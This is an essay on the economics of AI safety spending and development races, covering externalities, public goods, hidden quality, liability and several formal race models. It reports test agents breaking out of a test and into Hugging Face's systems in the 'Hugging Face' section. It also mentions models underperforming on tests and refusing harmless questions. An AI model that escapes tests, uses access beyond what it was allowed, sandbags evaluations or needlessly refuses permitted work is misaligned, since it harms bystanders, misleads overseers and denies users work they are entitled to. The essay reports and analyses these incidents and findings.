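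The weakest part of the example is the curve relating spending to risk. If society valued all eight billion human lives at $10 million each, the formula would give an optimal spend of only about $30 billion and a remaining risk of one in 40 million. That is hard to believe of a problem that researchers have not solved. If money were instead a hundred times less effective, making the exponent −s/200, the developer would spend nothing, because its first dollar would save it only five cents, and the risk would stay at 10 percent. Society, with the original $10,000 billion at stake, would spend about $322 billion and still face a risk of 2 percent. Making the developer count everyone's losses would therefore cut the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, but getting much below that at a bearable cost would take better science.

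The number of developers can matter too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that the temptation to cut corners grows with the number of actors, if the gain from doing so and the total harm are both fixed and each actor bears a roughly equal share of the harm. For example, cutting corners might earn a developer $10 billion and cost the industry $40 billion. With three developers, each bears about $13 billion of the harm it causes, so it holds back. With five, each bears $8 billion and goes ahead. This reasoning fits commercial losses, such as a collapse of public trust that hits every company in the market, but it fits extinction less well, because each company's staff would die however many rivals they had.

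### One best effort or the weakest contributor

Some of a developer's safety spending also benefits other developers. Published safety research and careful deployment by every developer are both public goods, but the market fails differently in each case.

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods by how people's contributions combine. For some goods the total matters, as when many households cut their emissions. For others, only the largest or only the smallest contribution matters. Hirshleifer illustrated the last case with a low-lying island where each landholder builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Scott Barrett, another economist, later applied the distinction to global problems. One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating smallpox required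 every country to eliminate it, because the disease threatened them all as long as it survived in one.

A published alignment method would be a best-effort good, since a second team that discovered the same thing would add little. Suppose three developers would each gain $10 billion from the method. If it costs $6 billion, any of them would pay for it alone rather than go without. But each may wait for another to pay, or all three may pay and waste $12 billion between them. If the method costs $15 billion, none of them will pay, although it would be worth $30 billion to the three together. A government or foundation could then pay for it without anyone else's agreement, which makes the underfunding of best-effort goods comparatively easy to fix.

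In practice, though, the best effort may have to come from inside a frontier developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that the top companies have internal systems more capable than any they release. A university team would happily publish its method but may have no suitable system to test it on. A company with such a system may prefer to keep secret any method that gives it an advantage over its rivals.

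Careful deployment is closer to the island's sea wall. If four developers each run a 0.1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe and a fifth runs a 20 percent risk, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 20.3 percent, assuming the risks are independent. If the four careful developers all halve their risks, it falls to 20.2 percent. This isn't a pure case of Hirshleifer's type, because every developer's risk adds to the total, but once one developer is careless, extra care by the others reduces the total very little.

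With a pure good of this kind, nobody gains by being the weakest. Each contributor is willing to match the others, as in the assurance game, but may doubt that they will contribute or may lack the means to do so itself. The smallpox campaign largely fit this pattern. The last countries with the disease wanted to be rid of it but were short of money and health workers, so other countries helped. A small AI company without safety researchers might be in the same position. The leading developers could then protect themselves more cheaply by lending it their methods and staff than by adding to their own precautions.

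But a developer may also be careless because it would lose customers by being careful. Giving it a free method changes nothing if using the method slows its product or delays its release. Much therefore depends on the alignment tax. If a published method carries no tax, even the least careful developer has no reason to refuse it, and one team's success protects everybody. The higher the tax, the more the outcome depends on whichever developer is least willing to accept it.

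### Quality that buyers cannot see

Customers could pay for alignment themselves, as car buyers pay for good brakes, but only if they can recognise it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show that when buyers can't judge quality, they won't pay extra for it, and sellers of good products can leave the market as a result.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that buyers would pay $100 a year more for a well-aligned AI assistant than for a badly aligned one, and that the well-aligned one costs its developer an extra $60 per customer. Everyone would gain if developers supplied it. But if buyers cannot tell the two apart and believe that half the assistants on sale are well aligned, they will pay only an extra $50 for any of them. A careful developer then loses $10 on each customer, while a careless one makes an extra $50. Some careful developers stop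 supplying well-aligned assistants, so the share on sale falls. Buyers find out and offer less, and this continues until nobody pays for alignment or supplies it.

This fits AI in one respect, because developers know things that outsiders do not. Bengio and colleagues mention the data a company used in training, the safety problems it encountered and the results of its internal tests. Companies have some good reasons to keep these private, including security and protecting their inventions, but secrecy can also hide bad practice.

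Akerlof's model fits poorly in another respect, because his seller knows whether the car is bad, while an AI developer often doesn't know how well aligned its own system is. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the more reliable models on standard tests. Neither a buyer nor a developer who relied on those scores would have noticed the problem. Some models have also performed worse in tests than they do elsewhere. Engineers in older industries can often show that a dangerous part will fail less often than a stated rate, but nobody can yet show this for a general-purpose AI system.

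Bengio and colleagues list gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information and market failures as separate problems. Many economists would count unequal information as a cause of market failure, as in the restaurant kitchen example. Separating unequal information from gaps in understanding is still useful, because a disclosure rule cannot produce knowledge that developers don't have.

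Perfect information would not be enough either, because a fully informed customer would have no more reason than before to pay for the safety of strangers. Customers' inability to see quality therefore explains underspending on everyday reliability much better than underspending on preventing catastrophes.

### Victims who cannot bargain or sue

The other people at risk might pay for their own safety. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that an externality need not cause waste if the people involved can bargain easily and know their rights. For example, residents can pay a factory to cut its smoke, or the factory can pay them to put up with it. In the first example above, another $9.2 billion of spending would prevent $198 billion in expected losses. Nearly all of those losses would fall on other people, who could therefore pay for the extra spending and still be much better off.

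Nobody is in a position to arrange a payment for more alignment spending, because billions of people would have to agree on what each should pay, each would do better to let the others pay, and most know little about the risk. People who are not yet born cannot take part, and a government that represents present voters has only weak reasons to represent future people. How much it matters that future people are left out depends partly on the curve. In the table, multiplying the loss by ten to allow for them raises spending from $12.4 billion to $17 billion. Counting society's losses instead of only the developer's own assets raises spending by about twice as much. On these numbers, someone who gives future people no weight should still want the developer to spend nearly four times as much as it does.

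Where people cannot bargain beforehand, courts can sometimes make the culprit pay afterwards, but only up to what the culprit owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose the law held the developer in the example liable for the full $10,000 billion. The developer has $100 billion and would already lose all of it in a catastrophe. The court could take nothing more, so the developer would still spend $3.2 billion. Liability would work far better for a fault that threatened $50 billion of damage to strangers and none to the developer, because the developer would then count in full a loss that it would otherwise ignore.

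Courts can fail to address smaller harms for other reasons. In discussing market failures, Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. Their example is the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. A system that makes such images may be doing what its user asked, so this is mainly a failure of social alignment.

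Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing law can assign responsibility for harm caused by AI. A victim may need to show which design choice caused the harm without being able to see the company's records. Responsibility may be divided among the developer, the firm that built an application on its model, the firm that deployed the application and the user. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, add to the uncertainty. Governments face a similar difficulty because a system trained in one country can cause harm in another.

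### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test and was a bystander, like a pedestrian at risk from a car with faulty brakes. Unlike the sexual images, the intrusion was something nobody had asked for. OpenAI's staff said the agents had acted in a way the company "did not intend", which makes the intrusion a failure of direct alignment that harmed a third party.

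Hugging Face and its users had to deal with part of the damage. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and keys, brought in outside investigators and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. The company also advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution, so some of the work fell to people even further from the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to five customer datasets, though Hugging Face found no damage to the other models and datasets that its customers use.

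OpenAI also used three million hours of chip time on its investigation, worth between $4 million and $15 million by the estimates that Forlini collected in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Some of that may have come from its existing research budget, but an OpenAI engineer said that the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security. Its reputation was also at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The harm was therefore only partly external, and OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent a repeat.

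Hugging Face then tried to bargain. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for the platform's users to build defences. The sum does not measure Hugging Face's losses, because Delangue was asking for a contribution to everyone's security. Later that month, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had committed to neither request and was not obliged to. Agreeing would also have set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to recur.

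This accident had a single prominent victim, and the company responsible admitted its part within days. Few AI accidents will offer better conditions for a private settlement. In *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, Ticong asks who should pay when one company's experiment creates work and risk for another that never agreed to take part, and advises affected companies to record their labour and outside expenses from the start. That is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but it would not help people who suffered small losses and never learned which system caused them.

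A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, making an argument close to the economist's. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that people and organisations that rely on connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

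The suit would return the cost to OpenAI in several ways, some much stronger than others. Xinhua reports a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, at most a tenth of what OpenAI's own investigation cost. A court might count far more violations, such as one for every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is suing over. That could be a much larger sum, but the profit from an internal test is hard to determine.

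An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either, because it would require more care without anyone having to estimate the harm in money. None of these measures would necessarily compensate Hugging Face, but deterrence doesn't depend on who receives the money, as long as the developer expects to pay it.

California's case also concerns hidden quality. The state contends that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading, and that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If so, a customer or investor who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have known of at most about a third of them. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports since the intrusion, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues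 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His objection has some support, since Anthropic found three similar cases when it searched its own records, according to Forlini.

Every lab may have the same problem because none of them can solve it technically, or because none has enough reason to take the necessary precaution. California takes the second view, blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn investigators in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from managers' decisions.

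An accident doesn't prove that a developer underspent, because a developer that spent exactly what society would choose would still have some accidents. A developer's failure to take a cheap, familiar precaution would be better evidence. Companies have long known how to monitor their own networks, although nobody yet knows how to train an agent that will never try to break out of a test. Delangue, who regarded constant monitoring of agents' records as elementary, told Forlini he was not sure why any frontier lab would fail to do it. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and that by OpenAI's own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

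## Why would developers race if all of them prefer to go slowly?

AI companies keep up a pace that their own leaders would rather reduce. Carelessness may explain why a developer misses a cheap precaution, but it does not explain this. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such an agreement is so hard to get.

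Economists study the question with formal models, more elaborate versions of the two careful-or-fast games. None of these models is detailed enough to predict what a particular company will do. They are useful for finding out which assumptions lead to a race, though their results don't all agree.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first of these models, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

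A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is small, all the teams are about equally capable, and the one that takes the fewest safety precautions wins.

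Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

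s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. Each wins half the time, and its AI then works half the time, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 1/2. But complete safety is not stable, because a team that cut its safety by one percentage point would gain a full point in its chance of winning and lose only half a point to accidents. This works like the prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two options.

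With an enmity of one half, the same two teams would choose complete safety without any agreement. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest that a firm might feel this way because being first may not be a great advantage, or because a disaster may threaten a wider economy that the firm cares about. They also note that the disaster in the model could be an accident that leads governments to ban the technology, rather than extinction. The equations would be the same because every firm would still lose its prize.

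Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1/2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
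| Five teams, enmity 1/2 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely throughout this table. An exception occurs when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because weak teams then take most of the risks and are less likely to win when more teams compete.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability. The result then depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. If the leader's safety is s, the second team could still win by setting its own safety Δ lower, for a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between teams. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety. A leader that is far ahead can be completely safe, but one that is only just ahead has to give up nearly all its safety. With two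 teams and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety averages one third, whereas teams that knew nothing about capabilities would choose one half.

### When AGI is worth less than nothing

Teams in the 2013 model cannot leave the race, so the model doesn't explain why a company would join a race that it expects to end badly. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, AGI has a negative expected value for firms when their number exceeds a critical level, but they race anyway because a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out.

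A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Four firms are racing to build AGI. If AGI is safe, the winner gains 10 and the others gain nothing. In a catastrophe, every firm loses 10, including any that had left the race. Because all four are hurrying, the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. The winner's expected payoff is therefore 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.

Before anyone has won, each firm has a one-in-four chance of the prize, so it expects 0.4 × 10/4 − 0.6 × 10 = −5. If one firm withdrew and this reduced the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 55 percent, that firm would expect −5.5. It therefore does better to stay in, and would leave only if its departure lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points.

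If all four firms withdrew, each would get 0 instead of −5. But they might not stay out for long. A firm working alone could take its time and perhaps reduce the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent, making AGI worth 6 to it. It would start work again, and the others would have the same reason to rejoin as before. So a firm that regrets the race may be unable to end it by leaving, or to trust the others if they all promise to leave.

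Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. The model may also explain why company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says such calls need not reflect public-minded restraint, since a limit on all firms would also relieve each one of the pressure to keep up.

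Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that firms would not hold back however bad the catastrophe might be. In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first takes almost everything, and a catastrophe ruins both. The loss from a catastrophe appears in a player's payoff whether it deploys or waits, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't make anyone wait, but it does enlarge what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

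The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if one player's restraint does nothing to reduce the total risk. In the example with four firms, one firm's withdrawal lowered the danger by five percentage points, so the firm would leave if it stood to lose more than 20 in a catastrophe. If its withdrawal had left the danger at 60 percent, staying in would have been better by exactly 1, whether each firm stood to lose 10 or 10,000.

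This assumption fits a developer that is sure a rival will release an equally dangerous system next week, but it fits poorly when rivals would slow down if the developer did. Tan defends it by saying the model covers a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Tan contrasts this model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable.

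### Three ranges of danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other throughout the race. Each firm can move at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Once either firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a hazard, which is the probability of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet.

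A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit its rival adds. Development costs nothing, so a firm slows down only because a disaster would end its profits or because of how its rival is likely to respond. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with a strategy of restraint, in which equally capable firms keep to the safe pace. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may wait, provided that safety knowledge is not too far behind.

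Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than the safe pace does. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by only α − β for each extra unit, because its rival's progress takes away some of the gain. Both are better off racing together if the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β). But a firm that slows down alone gives up the full α for each unit, since its rival keeps going, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − g) × α. Between these cutoffs, both firms would rather slow down together, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to race.

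In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety knowledge, their formulas give these payoffs to each firm, measured against its starting profit:

| Hazard | Both race | Both keep to the safe pace | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
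| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | The safe pace |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms earn more by racing, so they have no reason to coordinate on going slowly. The public may still lose badly. If the firms race forever, a constant hazard makes a disaster certain eventually, but they discount the future so heavily that this hardly affects their choice. The harm to the public is an externality, but the firms have no collective action problem among themselves, so more trust between them would not help anyone else.

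At 1.2, racing is no longer stable, because a firm at the edge of safety does better by holding back for a while, even if its rival never does. Only the middle range is strictly a coordination problem, like the assurance game.

A small difference in payoff can keep developers in the worse outcome. In another example from the middle range, a firm with a slight lead considers waiting for its rival. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from waiting and 0.3448 from racing at once. The leader therefore races for a gain of about 1.5 percent, although both firms would be much better off if they both settled at the safe pace.

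*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with the same three ranges. Only unsafe development is stable when the maximum risk is below about 52 percent, only safe development is stable above about 92 percent, and both are stable in between.

The AI race is a coordination problem in the strict sense only if developers fear AI enough to prefer slowing down together, but not enough for each to slow down alone. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the hazard, but real developers may not. A developer that believes the hazard is in the low range will race whatever the others promise, and a more worried rival that puts it in the middle range will then race too. The pace then depends on the least worried developer, unless the others are frightened enough to slow down by themselves.

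The prisoner's dilemma can also return if the firms cannot see what their rivals are doing. With a hazard of 0.9, a firm that abandons the safe pace and is caught at once earns 0.345, the same as if both had raced. If its rival never noticed and stayed at the safe pace, the firm would earn 0.417, more than the 0.400 it gets by cooperating. A long enough delay before discovery therefore makes cheating worthwhile, and both firms end up racing even though they prefer the safe pace.

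Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint possible. The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can use that information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, and the prospect of that response deters the rival from speeding up.

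### Why three labs hurry

These models show that a race can be stable, but not how much of it comes from each cause. Gan separates the contest for a prize from the hazard externality. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable, keep 5 percent for safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

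A lab's payoff depends on how soon it finishes, whether it wins the prize and whether there is a catastrophe. Suppose there are three labs, the prize is worth 3 and the rest of each lab's business is worth 1, so the prize is half of the industry's total value of 6. If the labs are level, each has a one-third chance of the prize and a total stake of 2.

Suppose one lab could finish a month sooner. Getting its money earlier is worth 0.25 percent of everything it expects to own. Its chance of winning also rises from 33.3 percent to about 35 percent. With a prize of 3, this is worth about 0.05, or another 2.5 percent. The month is therefore worth about 2.75 percent in total.

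Delay also reduces the danger. Gan measures the value of a month's delay by how much it reduces the hazard added up over the whole period. A reduction of 1 percent raises the chance of survival by about 1 percent of its current level, for example from 25 percent to 25.25 percent. A lab that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own models, which is a third of the total. To make up for the 2.75 percent that lab loses, a month's delay by all three labs would have to reduce the hazard by three times as much, or about 8.3 percent.

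Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. With N labs the formula is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's main case N is 3, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The hurdle is then made up of 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the externality and 7.5 for the contest, all in percent per month.

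A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab has a hurdle of only 0.25 percent. If all the labs slow down together, none falls behind and the danger from every lab is reduced, so the only loss comes from waiting. Suppose a month's delay would reduce the hazard by 5 percent. Under a common rule, each lab would give up 0.25 percent to gain 5 percent. Without the rule, a lab would give up 2.75 percent to gain about 1.7 percent if it waited alone, so it keeps going.

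The racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the labs put only 0.06 percent into capability research, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. They still finish within six years because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months, so even a very small share eventually becomes a large amount.

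Gan then removes each cause in turn:

| What is driving the labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest without the externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The danger is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, the danger falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the danger falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

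The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every benefit of speed, including its chance of the prize, were three times as large. Without the contest, there is little benefit to multiply. In this scenario, the externality alone does not explain the race, because it would raise the danger from 6 percent under a common rule to only 12 percent, far below 75 percent.

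All of these figures depend on assumptions. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50 percent research share. Nobody measured how much a head start helps a lab. Gan set κ at the value that makes racing labs choose a 50 percent share, so the 7.5 for the contest is what remains after accounting for discounting and the externality. With the same κ and a prize worth a quarter of the industry's value, the labs would put only 8.4 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

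The explanation depends even more on the level of danger. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle that fits a 50 percent research share would be only 1.7 percent a month. The contest would then account for 69 or 20 percent of the gap, depending on the order, and 44 percent on average. If the chance of catastrophe were below about 12 percent, no value of κ would fit, because discounting and the externality alone would make labs go that fast.

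This makes the labs' speed weaker evidence that the prize is important. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 percent, although these aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a takeoff at full speed. But labs act on their own estimates of the danger, and lab leaders who put it at 10 percent could race this fast without a contest. The externality may therefore explain more of a developer's hurry, and the contest less, when the developer is less worried.

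Adding labs has much the same effect in Gan's model as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. With two labs, the labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With four, those figures would rise to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and 81 percent.

Gan's race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game. If all three labs voluntarily adopted the common rule's pace, each would gain by speeding up again, because another month's delay would then be worth only 0.25 percent, far below the racing hurdle. Gan's labs choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot punish a lab that breaks its word, whereas labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. So whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how quickly they can see and respond to each other's moves.

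### The self-fulfilling race

Some critics say that nothing forces developers or governments to race, and that calling a race inevitable helps to start one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument about states, mainly the United States and China. People who want their country to race usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. The paper gives each state a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

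They then lower two of the numbers. The value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1, because it raises several risks and leaves less time to study each generation of AI systems before the next arrives. One risk is nuclear war, which could become more likely if AI helped one side find the other's missiles and submarines. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not allow a state to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

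| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the narrow sense that racing is not better for A in every case. Both choices give A 3 if B holds back, while racing gives A 1 instead of 0 if B races. Racing is therefore the better choice unless A is certain that B will hold back, as long as A's choice has no effect on B's.

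Their argument therefore relies on the claim that A's choice affects B's. They say that racing makes a state's rival more afraid of losing and more likely to think that mutual restraint is impossible. Let p be the chance that B holds back after seeing A hold back, and q the chance that B holds back after seeing A race. Holding back is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 1 + 2q. If B would certainly race after seeing A race, q is 0 and A should hold back whenever p is above one third. In that case A does not need to trust B much, but it does need to believe that B is watching and has not yet decided.

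In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave reasons to think that neither state had committed to racing. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between labs and countries, and developers published many of their leading models. If no race was under way, a state could start one by acting as though its rival were certain to race.

The formal models partly support this objection. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both outcomes are stable and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect, so two firms can race only because each expects the other to. Outside that range, expectations matter much less. A developer that believes the danger is low will race even if it trusts its rivals completely. In Gan's model, a lab would gain by speeding up even if it were sure its rivals would hold back.

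Distrust may also be too strong for one firm to overcome by changing its own outlook. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. If the firms consider this likely enough, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster, even if both would be willing to stop. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. Only with high trust will at least one firm probably stop in every stable outcome.

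Better monitoring doesn't always help in that model. If firms can quickly see when a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses less while it waits for the other to follow, but each firm is also more tempted to let the other go first. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore cause an agreement to stop together to fail, while a larger one can make it safe for one firm to stop before the other.

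Hassabis and Amodei could have said what they did in January even if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. A player in that game also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, and has an interest in persuading its rivals to slow down. Whether they held back once their rivals had stopped would show which game they are playing.

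## Do markets reward alignment by themselves?

Developers can end up in a race to cut safety only if safety puts them at a disadvantage. If customers would pay enough extra for a well-aligned system to more than cover the cost of aligning it, a developer that wanted to win would be careful out of self-interest, and its rivals would have to match it. Neither of the two games in which developers choose to be careful or fast would then describe the industry.

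There is some reason to expect markets to reward alignment, because a system that doesn't do what its user asks is a poor product. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that a language model that has only had its initial training on large amounts of text is awkward to use, since that training didn't make it helpful. This helps explain why most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT. OpenAI made this gain in direct alignment without a regulator requiring it.

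The essay also gives a less encouraging example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which was released with stricter safety limits than the competing Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The limits hindered some legitimate uses, and the competitors became more widely used, although they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways. Customers have little reason to pay for limits on an image generator, which largely protect other people, whereas InstructGPT's training benefited the customers who paid for it.

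The argument that markets will produce alignment by themselves applies mainly to direct alignment. It depends on how much alignment costs and whether buyers reward it.

### Is there still an alignment tax?

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Recent studies disagree about how firmly to expect a loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the loss in its definition of the tax, saying that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the safer the model became, the more general ability it lost. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, finds that existing studies measure different aspects of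 the trade-off and don't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

Work on the causes of the tax supports the second view. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the loss to the usual training method, in which a model learns to imitate complete safe answers that it did not write itself. This changes how the model handles every word of the answer, including reasoning unrelated to safety. Concentrating the training on the few words that matter for safety gave a better trade-off. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. Developers could adopt the method without new algorithms, and they are more likely to use techniques that are cheap and easy to integrate.

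Refusals make a model less useful in ways that ordinary benchmarks can miss. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 percent of sensitive questions about culture in 16 countries, and 12.4 percent of harmless ones. The gap was predicted by a model's training rather than its size, and in two families of openly available models, each further stage of training widened it. If this alignment tax depends on training, a developer that loses customers over needless refusals can try to reduce it by training its models differently.

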